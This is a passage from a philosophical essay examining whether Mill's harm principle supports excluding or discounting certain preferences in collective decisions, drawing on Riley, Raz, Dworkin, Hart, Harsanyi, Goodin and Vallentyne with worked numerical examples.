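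Riley (2024) replies in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem* that Mill didn't need modern psychology to see that competent adults make foolish choices, since he described their folly at length. If others would sometimes choose better, competence alone cannot explain why they may never interfere.

The competence view also seems better suited to paternalism than to disapproval, because the neighbours are the best judges of their own distress, even if they may be poor judges of what is good for the reader. At home, the view lets the reader decide, so nobody has to add up preferences. At the library, the decision would go to whoever is best at running libraries, and that person would still have to decide how much the neighbours' dislike should count.

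### Riley's infinite gap

Riley agrees that standard utilitarianism cannot support an absolute rule, but he thinks Mill held an unusual kind of utilitarianism that can. On his reading, Mill wanted to maximise "general happiness", which refers to each person's happiness taken separately, not a single total. Mill illustrated the distinction with a regiment, in which each man can be called a soldier but not the regiment.

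Mill also held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Riley takes a difference in quality to be infinite, so that no amount of a lower pleasure can equal even a little of a higher one. He counts security among the higher pleasures, meaning the feeling that comes from living under institutions that enforce everyone's basic rights, including liberty in self-regarding conduct. People may enjoy wrongfully interfering with that liberty, but their pleasure has only infinitesimal value compared with security.

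A two-level score shows how this works by giving each option one number for security and another for ordinary pleasure. The option with more security ranks higher, and ordinary pleasure matters only if security is equal. The numbers for pleasure are the strengths from the earlier case of the reader and the two neighbours. Adding them across people is a simplification, since Riley does not think general happiness requires such a total.

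| Decision | Option | Security | Ordinary pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at home | Leave the reader alone | 1 | 5 |
| Reading at home | Stop the reader | 0 | 6 |
| Library purchase | Buy the book | 1 | 5 |
| Library purchase | Do not buy it | 1 | 6 |

At home, the reader keeps the book because the reader's pleasure counts as 1 and the neighbours' pleasure in stopping the reader counts as 0. A thousand neighbours would raise that pleasure from 6 to 3,000, but the reader would still keep the book because none of it is counted.

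An ordinary weighted sum cannot guarantee this. Suppose one unit of security is worth 100 units of ordinary pleasure. Leaving the reader alone then scores 105, and 36 neighbours with preferences of strength 3 outweigh it with a total of 108. A higher exchange rate only increases the number of neighbours needed. Riley's ranking has no exchange rate, so no number of neighbours is enough.

A drawback of the ranking is that it gives security the same priority over pleasures that nobody objects to. A town would have to spend its entire budget for fairs and fireworks on the police if doing so raised its security from 1 to 1.001, however much its residents enjoyed these events. Such choices are hard to rule out because Riley describes security as a quantity that varies with which rights people have and how many people have them.

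The infinite gap also depends on speculative psychology. Mill suggested that simple feelings can combine into a new feeling with properties of its own, much as hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water. Riley acknowledges that this "mental chemistry" remains a hypothesis, and defends it partly on the ground that nobody has proved it false. That seems a weak basis for giving one pleasure infinitely more value than another.

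Like the thief analogy, the ranking depends on a theory of rights. Riley imagines someone who wants to stop another person from reading a book that defends atheism, and calls him a wrongdoer. The 0 in the table is there because stopping the reader violates a right. But the man may believe that justice requires him to act, and claim the higher pleasure for his own side. Riley can answer that the sentiment of justice includes beliefs that may be true or false, and that this man's belief about his rights is false. That answer already settles the case by what rights people actually have, and the infinite gap only ensures that numbers cannot reverse the decision.

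In the library case, if the reader has no right to the purchase, security is the same whichever option the library chooses. The choice therefore depends on ordinary pleasure, and the reader loses by 6 to 5. The neighbours' dislike counts in full because acting on it wrongs nobody.

### Dislike where nobody is forced

Mill expected people to act on their dislikes in private life. He says we may not only avoid a person whose character we think poor, but also warn others about him and prefer other people to him in "optional good offices", which are favours we owe to nobody. A woman with one ladder to lend may pass over a neighbour because she despises his taste in books. Her dislike affects who gets the ladder, but Mill thinks the neighbour has no right to complain.

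Mill does not say whether a public body, like an individual, may act on dislike. He allows individuals to do so because each of us may exercise our own individuality, which a library does not have. He also makes an exception for favours that "tend to [the disliked person's] improvement", which might well include lending a library book. The passage therefore shows that Mill did not object to every use of dislike, but not how much weight a library should give it.

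The analogy with the thief doesn't help much either, because it depends on the purse belonging to someone else. If the thief and the owner both paid into a fund for a new bench, the thief's views about where to put it would count as much as the owner's. The library's money is like the bench fund, so neighbours who oppose the purchase are not trying to take anything that belongs to the reader alone.

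The best evidence for discounting comes from Mill's remarks on Sundays. Mill allows the law to guarantee a weekly day of rest, because each worker has a direct interest in other workers' stopping too. He rejects restrictions on Sunday amusements, because the only possible ground for them is that the amusements are religiously wrong. He sees the same intolerance in attempts to stop Sunday trains and in "the resistance to the opening of Museums". When a public museum stays shut, nobody is fined and people can still amuse themselves elsewhere, as when the library declines to buy a book. Yet Mill says the state of mind behind the resistance is fundamentally that of the old persecutors.

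Mill was judging the objectors' motives, and he did not say how a museum's managers should count objections. He may also have thought that closing the doors stopped people from doing what their own religion permits, which would make this a case of interference after all. Still, the remark gives a town some reason to ignore Cora's religious objection when it decides whether to open a facility it already owns. It helps less with the library's purchase, because a neighbour who dislikes the book may also want the money spent on a gardening manual.

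## Whether Mill's reasons against coercion also apply to discounting preferences

Mill's harm principle can be extended from coercion to the counting of preferences only as far as his reasons for limiting coercion also apply there. Similarly, if a swimming pool bans running because wet tiles are slippery, that reason does not justify banning running in the dry car park outside.

### Mill's arguments, one at a time

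Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If an official halves Ada's 6 because he thinks cold water is bad for her, he is putting his own guess ahead of the best evidence about what is good for her. Mill's argument therefore counts against the discount even though nobody is keeping her out of the pond. The philosopher Jonathan Quong's definition of paternalism covers such cases. *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* (Billingham, 2017) explains that Quong thinks an act is paternalistic if it aims at another person's good and comes from a negative judgement about that person's ability to pursue it. The act need not involve force. In one of Quong's examples, a woman expects her boyfriend to watch football instead of finishing a conference paper, so she offers him dinner at his favourite restaurant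 if he finishes it.

An official can discount Cora's preference for a closed pond without thinking that she misjudges her own good. He can accept that the closure matters to her as much as she says and still hold that her preference should not decide how Ada spends her Sundays. By Mill's argument, Ada is the expert on what is good for her, so the argument protects preferences about one's own life but not preferences about someone else's.

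Mill also wanted room for experiments in living. Ten explains on The Victorian Web that these let people learn from their own and other people's mistakes, and that Mill regarded freedom as an ingredient of individuality as well as a means to it. An experiment can fail for lack of shared resources even if nobody forbids it. If six families ask the town for an empty hall where they can teach their children together, the town might give their request half weight because it finds them odd. They could still teach at home, but the school might never open, so Mill's argument for experiments is also a reason against this discount.

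Mill's objection to how restraint affects people's development is not a reason against discounting the preferences of the neighbours who want the families stopped. He wrote that restraining people through others' "mere displeasure" develops "nothing valuable" except the strength to resist. When the town ignores the neighbours' displeasure, it does not restrain them, and they may still hold their opinion and argue for it. Mill did think that taking part in public affairs educates citizens, so neighbours who stop voting because the town ignores their views may lose something. But this would be equally true if the town ignored their views for any other reason.

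Mill's argument from fallibility applies less well to discounting preferences. Mill held that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. He answered the objection that governments must always act on fallible judgements by saying that we may rely on an opinion that has survived open challenge, but may not assume it is true in order to prevent the challenge. Discounting Cora's preference doesn't silence her. She can still write to the newspaper, and if she persuades the council that Sunday swimming does real damage, it can restore the weight of her preference.

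Officials can still make mistakes when they sort preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) describes what the philosopher David Lewis called the "mixture problem". Truth and error may be so mixed that nobody can suppress the error without also suppressing the truth. Cora's 6 may combine a religious objection with a reasonable worry about parked cars, and an official who excludes the whole 6 because of the objection also excludes the worry.

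Such mistakes are harder to correct if the filter also applies to votes about the filter. Suppose 55 of a town's 100 residents want to abolish the filter and 45 want to keep it. Officials decide that 20 of the 55 want this only so that their harmful preferences will count again, and exclude their votes. The town then keeps the filter by 45 votes to 35. This comes close to what Mill objected to, because the town is using a judgement to prevent a challenge to that judgement.

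Mill's fear of majorities can support a filter on which preferences count. If a majority's dislike of a minority has no weight, it can't help the majority win. But someone has to write the filter, and Mill thought that wherever one class is dominant, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests and feelings of superiority. His examples include the morality between planters and the black people they enslaved, and between men and women. A council of planters asked to list harmful preferences would probably have included the wish to abolish slavery. So the fear of majorities is also a reason not to let the strongest party choose the filter, whether or not the filter mentions harm.

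Mill had a separate set of objections to government action that does not infringe liberty. He divided them into three kinds in *Objections to Government Interference*. Individuals may do the job better, they may learn from doing it themselves, and the government may gain power it does not need. The third objection applies to an office that inspects residents' preferences, even if the office never forces anyone to do anything.

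Mill's arguments count against discounting some preferences and in favour of discounting others, but none of them makes harm the test for which preferences to discount. His first argument implies that an official who discounts Ada's wish in order to protect her is wrong to do so, whether or not her swimming disturbs Ben.

### Raz on coercion and autonomy

Mill wanted people to care about one another's good, but he thought they could promote it by means other than "whips and scourges". Joseph Raz made a similar distinction central to his political theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz set no limits in principle on the moral goals a state may pursue, but he limited the means.

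Raz's argument starts from autonomy, which requires an adequate range of valuable options and independence, meaning that nobody else's will controls one's choices. Raz thought coercion violates independence and expresses domination and disrespect. He also called criminal penalties a "global and indiscriminate invasion of autonomy", since a prisoner loses work, family life and much else unrelated to the offence. The state may coerce people to prevent harm because harm reduces autonomy. Pursuing a worthless option does not reduce anyone's autonomy, so coercing people out of it would reduce autonomy without protecting any.

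The state may still discourage worthless options without coercion, such as by subsidising better ones. *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of Raz's book, argues that a state that promotes good lives is compatible with the harm principle because it does so without coercion. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009) points out that Raz thought autonomy valuable only when people use it to pursue morally upright ends.

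If Raz is right about why coercion needs a special justification, the harm principle doesn't restrict how a town weighs preferences. The library could give less weight to requests for worthless books without showing that the books harm anyone. His argument therefore doesn't support the protective rule. It doesn't support the exclusionary rule either, because it doesn't require the town to exclude harmful preferences.

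One reply is that coercion often does little damage to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jermaine Pennant, a footballer who played in England's top division while wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for a drink-driving offence. He plainly still had valuable options. Raz answers that coercion has acquired a symbolic meaning. Because it usually narrows people's options, it expresses contempt by convention, even when it does not narrow them.

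This answer also applies to some discounts. In a country where every adult has one vote, a woman who learns that hers will count as half a vote may think this shows more contempt for her than a parking fine does, although only the fine is coercive. The insult is probably worst if a government discounts everything she wants. It seems milder if a published rule discounts one kind of preference, no matter who holds it.

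However, an argument from symbolic meaning gives harm no special status. The encyclopedia compares Raz's argument with one by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who thinks the criminal law should protect dignity even where nobody's welfare or autonomy suffers. Dan-Cohen defends the conviction of a man who beat his wife when she drank, even assuming she had asked him to do so as a cure for her alcoholism. If an act's meaning can justify coercion where there is no harm, the meaning of discounting a preference might also make it wrong to discount a harmful one.

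Quong argues that Raz's non-coercive methods violate autonomy too. Raz himself held that manipulation violates independence, and Quong thinks that subsidies are manipulative. The state takes money that citizens would rather have kept to spend as they wished, and uses it to make one option cheaper so that they will choose it. Billingham answers that this assumes the citizens were entitled to the money. If they owe one another an adequate range of options, the tax only collects what they owe.

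By Quong's test, the town does not manipulate Cora if it discounts her preference only so that Ada can swim, because it is not trying to change what Cora chooses. It would come closer to manipulation if it tried to make religion less attractive by announcing that religious objections count for half.

Billingham's answer depends on what people owe one another, and the same question arises about how much weight to give their preferences. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, Raz wrote that one person can harm another by denying him what he is due, even if this leaves him no worse off than before. On this view, the town harms Cora by discounting her preference if it owes every resident equal weight, but not if it owes her only a hearing. The harm principle does not settle which the town owes her.

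Another kind of autonomy has little to do with coercion. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) studies deference to people's own attitudes to risk. Suppose two people have the same illness, and a health service must choose one medicine for both. The first medicine will raise each patient's welfare from 0 to 5. The second will raise one patient to 10 and leave the other at 0, and each has an even chance of being the one who benefits. Both patients know the odds and prefer the second medicine. If the service buys the first anyway, it coerces nobody, but it disregards a preference that both patients have about their own lives.

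This gives Ada a better complaint than Cora. Cibinel assumes that only self-interested preferences can legitimately count in social choice. If the town ignores Cora's wish about Ada's Sundays, it does not override any attitude Cora has towards her own risks.

### What a count leaves out

Mill's principle concerns what people do to others. In a collective choice, it can be hard to identify a harmful act or a person responsible for it. Suppose 20,000 residents vote on raising the speed limit on a ring road, and engineers expect the higher limit to cause one extra death every two years. The vote is 12,000 to 8,000 in favour. A court can examine what a driver did when he hit a pedestrian, but a resident who wants a higher limit may have done nothing about it except vote. The limit would still have gone up if any one of the 12,000 had not voted.

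The victim is equally hard to identify, because nobody knows in advance who will die, and it may be someone who voted for the change. Someone applying a preference filter can still estimate the harm an option would do, but cannot trace that harm to one person's preference as a court traces an injury to a driver.

Consent also becomes harder to use when a rule applies to everyone. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's liberalism as including the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that nobody wrongs a person by doing what that person has consented to. Two boxers can consent to each other's punches without asking anyone else, but the residents can't consent separately to a speed limit that applies to them all. The 12,000 may accept the danger for themselves, but not for the other 8,000, and requiring everyone's consent would give each resident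 a veto.

A penalty can be proportionate to the harm it prevents, so a town can fine a noisy neighbour and imprison a violent one. Feinberg also required that no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. A town can adjust the weight of a preference just as finely, but it can't control the effect in the same way. At the pond, a discount on Cora's preference changes the result only if it takes her weight below two thirds. If Ben wanted quiet with a strength of 7 instead of 2, the pond would stay closed even if Cora's preference had no weight. The effect of a discount depends on what everyone else wants, which has nothing to do with how harmful the discounted preference is.

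Anyone who proposes coercion also has the burden of proof. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, refers to a "general presumption against coercion", under which society leaves people alone unless someone shows good reason to interfere. A count of preferences has no similar default, because the town must give Cora's preference some weight, even if that weight is 0, and counting it fully affects Ada just as ignoring it affects Cora. The town could presume equal weights, in line with H. L. A. Hart's objection that ignoring some preferences undercounts the people who hold them. But that presumption is based on equality, and someone who starts from liberty might instead ask Cora to show why her wishes about Ada's Sundays should count at all.

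Finally, people who aren't coerced can often act alone. The reader at home needs no one's agreement to open the book and so always decides the outcome, while a voter with full weight only shares control. If 1,000 other residents vote by tossing coins, one more vote breaks a tie in about one election in 40. A single resident who loses that vote therefore loses much less control than a reader who loses the right to read. A group of 200 like-minded residents loses far more if the town excludes them all, even though each had little control alone.

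### When excluding a preference creates a reason to interfere

Planners use total satisfaction to decide what to do, and if a person's satisfaction doesn't count toward the total, they may think she needs correcting. Discounting her preferences may therefore affect her freedom, even though it has so far seemed only to change a number.

Dworkin thought that a utilitarian should ignore external preferences, as well as preferences about one's own life that depend on them, such as wanting less of some good on condition that other people have more. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) considers what this would mean for an ascetic who wants to leave more for others. A utilitarian planner would count the comforts he gives up but not the satisfaction he gets from giving them up. His way of life would look like a mistake to the planner, who would have a reason to make him consume more.

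Chang makes the same point about environmentalists who recycle out of moral conviction. Suppose recycling takes a woman 3 units of effort a week and gives her 5 units of moral satisfaction. Suppose also that it neither helps nor harms anyone else, and that the town would have to spend 1 unit to stop her.

| | With her moral satisfaction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | −3 | −3 |
| Moral satisfaction | 5 | not counted |
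| **Value of her recycling** | 2 | −3 |
| **Net effect of stopping her** | −3 | 2 |

If her moral satisfaction counts, stopping her destroys 2 units of value and costs another 1. If it doesn't count, stopping her saves 3 units of effort at a cost of 1, so the planner has a reason to stop her, by force if necessary. Chang doesn't think Dworkin meant to endorse such policies, but argues that Dworkin's notion of social welfare would justify them in theory.

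Chang cites a similar example from the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. One opera singer performs for money, while another would not perform for the money alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing an audience. If that enjoyment does not count, her performance looks like a waste of her time, and Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the theory would not permit her to sing.

A town could prevent the worst results by keeping Mill's original principle alongside the filter. It then could not force the woman to stop recycling, however much it expected to gain. Treating her liberty as a right that no total can override would protect her in the same way. But these limits apply only to force, so the planner would still have a reason to move the recycling centre to the far side of town.

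Chang's solution is to change what the filter excludes. It relies on Harsanyi's principle of "preference autonomy", that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. Moral convictions should therefore count when they shape someone's own life, but not when they concern how other people should live. On this view, if a man finds pornography immoral, his wish not to see it in the street can count as a reason to restrict public displays, but his wish that other people not look at it at home should not count.

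The meddling rule gives similar results because it excludes only preferences about other people's self-regarding conduct, so it counts both the recycler's satisfaction and the ascetic's. The exclusionary rule also counts them, since neither person harms anyone, but it creates a similar problem where the harm is small.

Suppose a man's preference for playing the drums in the evening has strength 5, and his neighbour loses a little sleep, which counts as a harm of 1. Interference would probably fail Mill's second step, the test of general welfare, because the preference outweighs the harm. *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* discusses a similar reason for doubting that harm is always enough to justify coercion: preventing a minor harm may not be worth what is lost in doing so. Under the exclusionary rule, however, the preference that would have protected the drummer at Mill's second step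 doesn't count, because satisfying it would harm someone. Only the neighbour's lost sleep remains, so the town has a reason to stop him.

### When the town enforces the result

A filter can also affect who is coerced, because towns enforce many of their collective decisions. When Cora's preference has full weight, the pond closes and a warden can fine Ada for swimming. Halving that weight keeps the pond open, but if the town then halves the weight of Ada's preference as well, the pond closes by 5 to 3 and the warden can fine her again. Whoever chose the weights did not force Ada to do anything, but their choice determined whether the warden could fine her.

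Mill's principle applies directly to the fine, and Cora's disapproval is not a harm on Mill's view. If her disapproval closes the pond, the town is fining Ada for a reason Mill ruled out. The town can avoid this by refusing to enforce the result or by leaving her disapproval out of the count. If Ben could show that swimmers' noise damages his health, the same fine might be justified, because it would then prevent a harm.

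Mill's principle therefore supports a preference filter for decisions that will end in coercion. Preferences about someone else's self-regarding conduct should not count in these decisions, because Mill limits the reasons for using force. This is the meddling rule, restricted to enforced decisions.

American constitutional law contains a similar idea. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the Supreme Court held that a state could not take custody of a child from a divorced mother for marrying a man of another race. The Court accepted that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but held that the law "cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". If a court had counted the neighbours' prejudice against the mother, it would have taken the child on their behalf, though they would not have done so themselves.

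Thomas Nagel reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that nobody should treat people merely as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a state does this if it forces people to serve an end that they cannot be given adequate reason to share. Nagel would therefore exclude some values as grounds for coercion, even if they are true. Ada has no adequate reason to share Cora's religious aim, so that aim should not help to justify the fine.

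One objection in the encyclopedia is that the result may depend entirely on what counts as an "adequate reason". People with strict religious or moral views usually think everybody ought to accept their reasons. If the test is whether Ada ought to share Cora's aim, the town must decide whether Cora is right about Sundays, which Nagel hoped to avoid. Mill's version is easier to apply here, since the town only has to ask whether Ada's swimming harms anyone.

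This argument doesn't cover every public decision, even though taxes are compulsory and, as Billingham notes, even subsidies are indirectly coercive because taxes fund them. If the library's budget is already fixed, the choice between a thriller and a gardening manual doesn't change anybody's tax bill. The neighbours' dislike of the thriller may affect which book the library buys without affecting whom the state coerces. If they vote against a higher library tax because they dislike the thriller, their dislike helps to prevent coercion, and Mill's principle gives the town no reason to ignore it.

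## Proposals to exclude preferences, and whether harm is their test

Mill's principle gives a town a reason to ignore some preferences when the town will enforce the result. Philosophers and economists have proposed excluding certain preferences from collective decisions of every kind, usually to keep utilitarianism from endorsing results that almost everyone finds abhorrent. If harm were the natural test for excluding a preference, these proposals would probably use it.

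### A minority that the majority hates

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which most citizens despise a small minority so much that merely knowing of its presence distresses them. As Chang reports, Williams thought a utilitarian calculation might well support removing the minority, and he asked whether the majority's distress should count at all.

Suppose the minority has ten members, each of whom would lose 1,000 units of welfare if the government expelled them. Each person who hates them would gain 2 units. The minority would lose 10,000 units altogether, so expelling them would raise total welfare if more than 5,000 people hated them.

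R. M. Hare replied that critics of utilitarianism rely on "fantastic cases". He conceded that the Nazis ought to have got their way if their desire to be rid of the Jews had outweighed all the suffering this caused, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such intense desires. Chang answers that the desires need not be intense if enough people have them. In the example, each hater gains only a five-hundredth of what each victim loses. Discounting the haters' preferences only raises the number needed:

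| Weight of the haters' preferences | Haters needed for expulsion to raise the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,001 |
| ½ | 10,001 |
| 1/100 | 500,001 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

In a country of 50 million people, even giving such preferences a weight of one hundredth might not protect a sect of ten. Chang therefore thinks a filter has to exclude them completely.

Hare also argued that our moral intuitions suit ordinary life and may mislead us about unusual cases. That possibility does not show that they mislead us about this case. Counting prejudice can also change the answer to ordinary questions. If admitting some foreign workers would bring a country 100 units of benefit and 95 of crowding, 6 units of xenophobic displeasure would be enough to keep them out. Finally, Hare hoped that people with harmful desires would change if institutions discouraged those desires. Chang objects that we would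 still oppose genocide even if we learned that the haters would never change.

A sum of welfare gives these results because it depends on how much people gain, not on the source of the gain. Amartya Sen described two ways for a poor man to gain at a richer man's expense. In one, the government gives him some of the richer man's money. In the other, it lets him torture the richer man for pleasure. If the poor man's welfare ends up at 8 and the richer man's at 6 either way, a theory based only on welfare has to rank the two outcomes equally.

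### Filtering what goes into the sum

A constitution could protect the minority by giving its members a right not to be expelled. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political theorist Goodin calls such a right an output filter, because it removes an option no matter how much welfare the option would produce. He calls a filter that excludes preferences an input filter.

Goodin thinks rights are not enough. Even if the constitution forbids expelling a minority, the preferences of people who hate its members still affect every choice that remains. When the town picks a site for a new school, for example, those preferences can push the school as far as possible from the minority's street. He also thinks a state insults people when it weighs other citizens' wish to degrade them, even if it never acts on the result. A council that added up how much its residents would enjoy expelling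 a family would show the family disrespect, even if the constitution prevented the expulsion.

Goodin first looks for reasons to justify an input filter within a person's own preferences, so that the state can still claim to respect what that person wants. A smoker who keeps trying to quit has a preference about his preferences, and the state serves it by ignoring his desire to smoke. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt probably has plans that depend on his staying alive. People may also each agree to stop meddling if everyone else does.

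None of these reasons is harm to others. They give the state grounds to intervene with the smoker and the driver, who may endanger only themselves, but not with a well-informed bully who is happy with his own character.

Goodin has a separate argument about sadistic bullies. A sadist gets more satisfaction from humiliating a man than from kicking a dog, because society recognises that the man has dignity. His pleasure therefore depends on the recognition he wants public policy to withdraw, and the state can side with his implicit preference for keeping it over his explicit preference for withdrawing it. The argument is ingenious, but it fails against a sadist who simply enjoys inflicting pain. It also seems to leave room for a sadist who wants people in general to have dignity but wants an exception for his victim.

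A large and secure majority gains nothing from the truce, so the truce is least reliable where a minority most needs it. Goodin accepts that such a majority tolerates rules protecting a permanent minority only because of its moral principles.

Goodin considers disregarding someone's demand gentler than forcing that person to do something, and one of his practical proposals is gentler still. Legislatures already forbid their members to insult one another, and he would extend the ban to insults against groups of citizens. Representatives could still vote as their prejudiced constituents wished, so the rule would limit what they say in debate without changing the weight of any preference.

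### Double counting and undercounting

Ronald Dworkin would count personal preferences, which are about what one gets or does oneself, and exclude external preferences, which are about what others get or do. His example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. The policy does the same harm to black applicants in either case, yet Dworkin would count only the first preference.

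The filter also extends to personal preferences that depend on external ones. This extension gave a planner a reason to stop Chang's recycler, and it also covers a white student's wish for white classmates when that wish comes from prejudice.

Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. He thought my chance of getting what I want should depend on what other people want for themselves, not on how much they like me or my way of life. H. L. A. Hart disputed this in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino, *Rights*, 1992). Hart took up Dworkin's example of a swimming pool that some non-swimmers support. Suppose 40 swimmers want the pool, 50 residents would rather have a car park, and 20 non-swimmers want the pool only for the swimmers' sake. If all preferences are equally strong, the pool wins 60 to 50 when the town counts everyone, and loses 50 to 40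 when it excludes the 20 non-swimmers.

Nobody's preference counts twice in the first total. Hart therefore called the exclusion of the non-swimmers "undercounting", and the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Dworkin later explained that he had used "double counting" only to summarise his argument.

Dworkin's argument seems to concern hostile preferences. He thought that if a majority's contempt for a way of life tips the balance against it, the state fails to treat the people who live that way as equals. Hart denies that defeat always means they are regarded as unequal. It may mean only "You and your supporters are too few", and a minority that can keep arguing may win later. When England legalised some homosexual relationships in 1967, the support of heterosexuals with no personal stake may have tipped the balance. Their preferences were also external, so Dworkin's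 proposal would have excluded them along with the hostile ones.

Hart seems right that the trouble with a hostile preference is what its holder demands, since a friendly preference is also about other people. Baker suggested a narrower filter that would exclude external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. This would keep the friendly non-swimmers' preferences. But Chang cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who points out that people can think heterosexuality is the only moral form of sexuality without thinking that anyone has less worth. Cora may likewise regard Ada as her equal and want the pond closed for the good of Ada's soul, in which case Baker's filter leaves Cora's 6 in the sum.

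Goodin describes behaviour that raises a different problem for Dworkin. Anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because their concern for the community grew during the discussion. Goodin thinks people making decisions together tend to suppress their selfish preferences and express their public-spirited ones. Dworkin's filter would discard many of the preferences the villagers expressed and count the ones they kept to themselves.

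Since ballots do not record voters' reasons, Dworkin did not expect officials to sort votes in this way. He instead proposed rights to protect the liberties that prejudice is likely to defeat. Hart found it paradoxical that, on Dworkin's argument, people have fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant, because prejudice then threatens fewer liberties.

### A Nazi's theory of justice

Dworkin's later argument does not depend on double counting. He imagined a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. This view contradicts utilitarianism, which holds that everyone's preferences should weigh equally, so a utilitarian has to regard the Nazi's view as false. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian cannot stay neutral and treat the Nazi's political preference like a preference for tea or coffee.

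This seems to confuse accepting a theory with satisfying someone who holds it. An atheist on a town council can give weight to a believer's wish for a church without conceding that God exists. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) also questions whether counting the Nazi's preference would involve a contradiction. If the preference prevailed in a utilitarian sum, the justification for satisfying it would be that doing so maximised utility, which is not why the Nazi thinks his theory is true.

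Chang agrees that there is no strict contradiction, but finds the position awkward. A utilitarian who counts political preferences becomes partly a political pollster, and may have to sacrifice some people's personal interests to carry out a theory he thinks is false.

The argument also sorts preferences badly. It would exclude the political preferences of people who accept John Rawls's theory of justice, because that theory, though far more attractive than Nazism, is also not utilitarian. But it would not exclude the preferences of people who hate their neighbours without holding any political theory, or those of a white man who wishes black people well but takes more pleasure in the success of other white people.

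Joel Feinberg had another reason for excluding moralistic preferences. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, he objected that moralistic laws take away their victims' autonomy. This is an objection to coercion, so it has much less force when a library declines to buy a book.

### Malice and goodwill

Harsanyi excludes preferences according to their motive, so his test can exclude hateful preferences even when they don't rest on a theory. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but at first counted people's kindly preferences for their families and friends. He argued that utilitarians satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, the malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part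 of his personality has no claim to be considered.

Harsanyi's argument is hard to reconcile with one of his own arguments for utilitarianism, in which someone chooses principles without knowing who he will be. Suppose this person has an equal chance of being any of ten people. Nine of them would each gain 2 units of utility from tormenting the tenth, who would lose 10. The expected gain is (9 × 2 − 10) ÷ 10, or 0.8, so a self-interested chooser would allow the torment. Chang reports the philosopher Eric Rakowski's objection that utilitarians who exclude external preferences abandon their theory's "motivating idea". Chang replies by starting from a different idea, an ideal observer with equal concern for everyone. This removes the inconsistency but gives up Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism.

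Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude any satisfaction if they hold that all satisfactions are of the same quality. He proposes ranking kinds of satisfaction instead, as in the two-level score that put the reader's security above the neighbours' pleasure.

Counting people's goodwill towards others can also be unfair. If officials all feel warmly towards their own tribe, counting those feelings will direct public money to that tribe, even though nobody wishes the other tribes harm. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, including benevolent ones.

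### When a filter leaves everyone worse off

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, gives suspect preferences a limited role instead of ignoring them. He calls welfare unauthorized when it comes from a source that a moral theory treats as suspect, such as malice. In his main example, Robert must play either disco or opera for Maria, who likes disco but not opera. Robert likes both equally but also enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes. Robert's filtered welfare leaves out that enjoyment.

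| | Robert | Maria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco, full welfare | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, full welfare | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Disco, filtered welfare | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, filtered welfare | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The options tie at 120 on full welfare, so a utilitarian may choose opera even though Maria gets nothing from it. Disco wins by 120 to 60 on filtered welfare, and that result seems right.

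Vallentyne then supposes that Maria still dislikes the sound of opera but also has a meddlesome wish that Robert should listen to it, so strong that her full welfare from opera is 70. Robert's is still 120. If the filter excludes her meddling and his malice, disco still wins by 120 to 60. Yet both would be better off with opera, Robert by 120 to 60 and Maria by 70 to 60.

When one option is best on filtered welfare, his solution is to rule out any option that would give somebody less full welfare than that one. He then chooses the remaining option with the most full welfare. In the first case this rules out opera, because it would take Maria from 60 to 0. In the second case opera leaves nobody worse off, so it wins by 190 to 120.

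This procedure would also protect Williams's minority. Judged by filtered welfare, the government should leave the ten people alone. Expulsion would make them worse off than that, so no number of haters could justify it. The haters' satisfaction would still count in choices where counting it made nobody worse off.

A weakness of the procedure is that a slight loss to one person can block very large gains to many others. Vallentyne replies that these gains come from sources such as malice or racism, and that in real life those who gain could almost always compensate those who lose.

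Vallentyne deliberately leaves open what makes welfare unauthorized. In another example, Maria loves music so intensely that she would gain 600 units of welfare from Bach and 550 from Beethoven, while Robert would gain 50 and 60. Her enthusiasm would decide in favour of Bach, and Vallentyne allows a theory to treat its excess as unauthorized. She bears Robert no malice and her taste concerns only her own listening, so a theory that discounts the excess must do so for some reason other than malice or meddling.

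### Four preferences

The filters disagree even about simple cases. Consider four preferences:

- A man hopes that his rival's house will burn down, though neither he nor anyone else will do anything about it.
- A woman without children wants the town to build a playground for other people's children.
- A factory owner wants to save money by dumping waste in the river, which would give bathers a rash.
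- A man likes to smoke a pipe alone at home.

| | The fire | The playground | The waste | The pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm to others** | Only if the wish came true | None | A rash | None |
| **Object** | Someone else | Other people | Himself | Himself |
| **Motive** | Malice | Kindness | Profit | Enjoyment |
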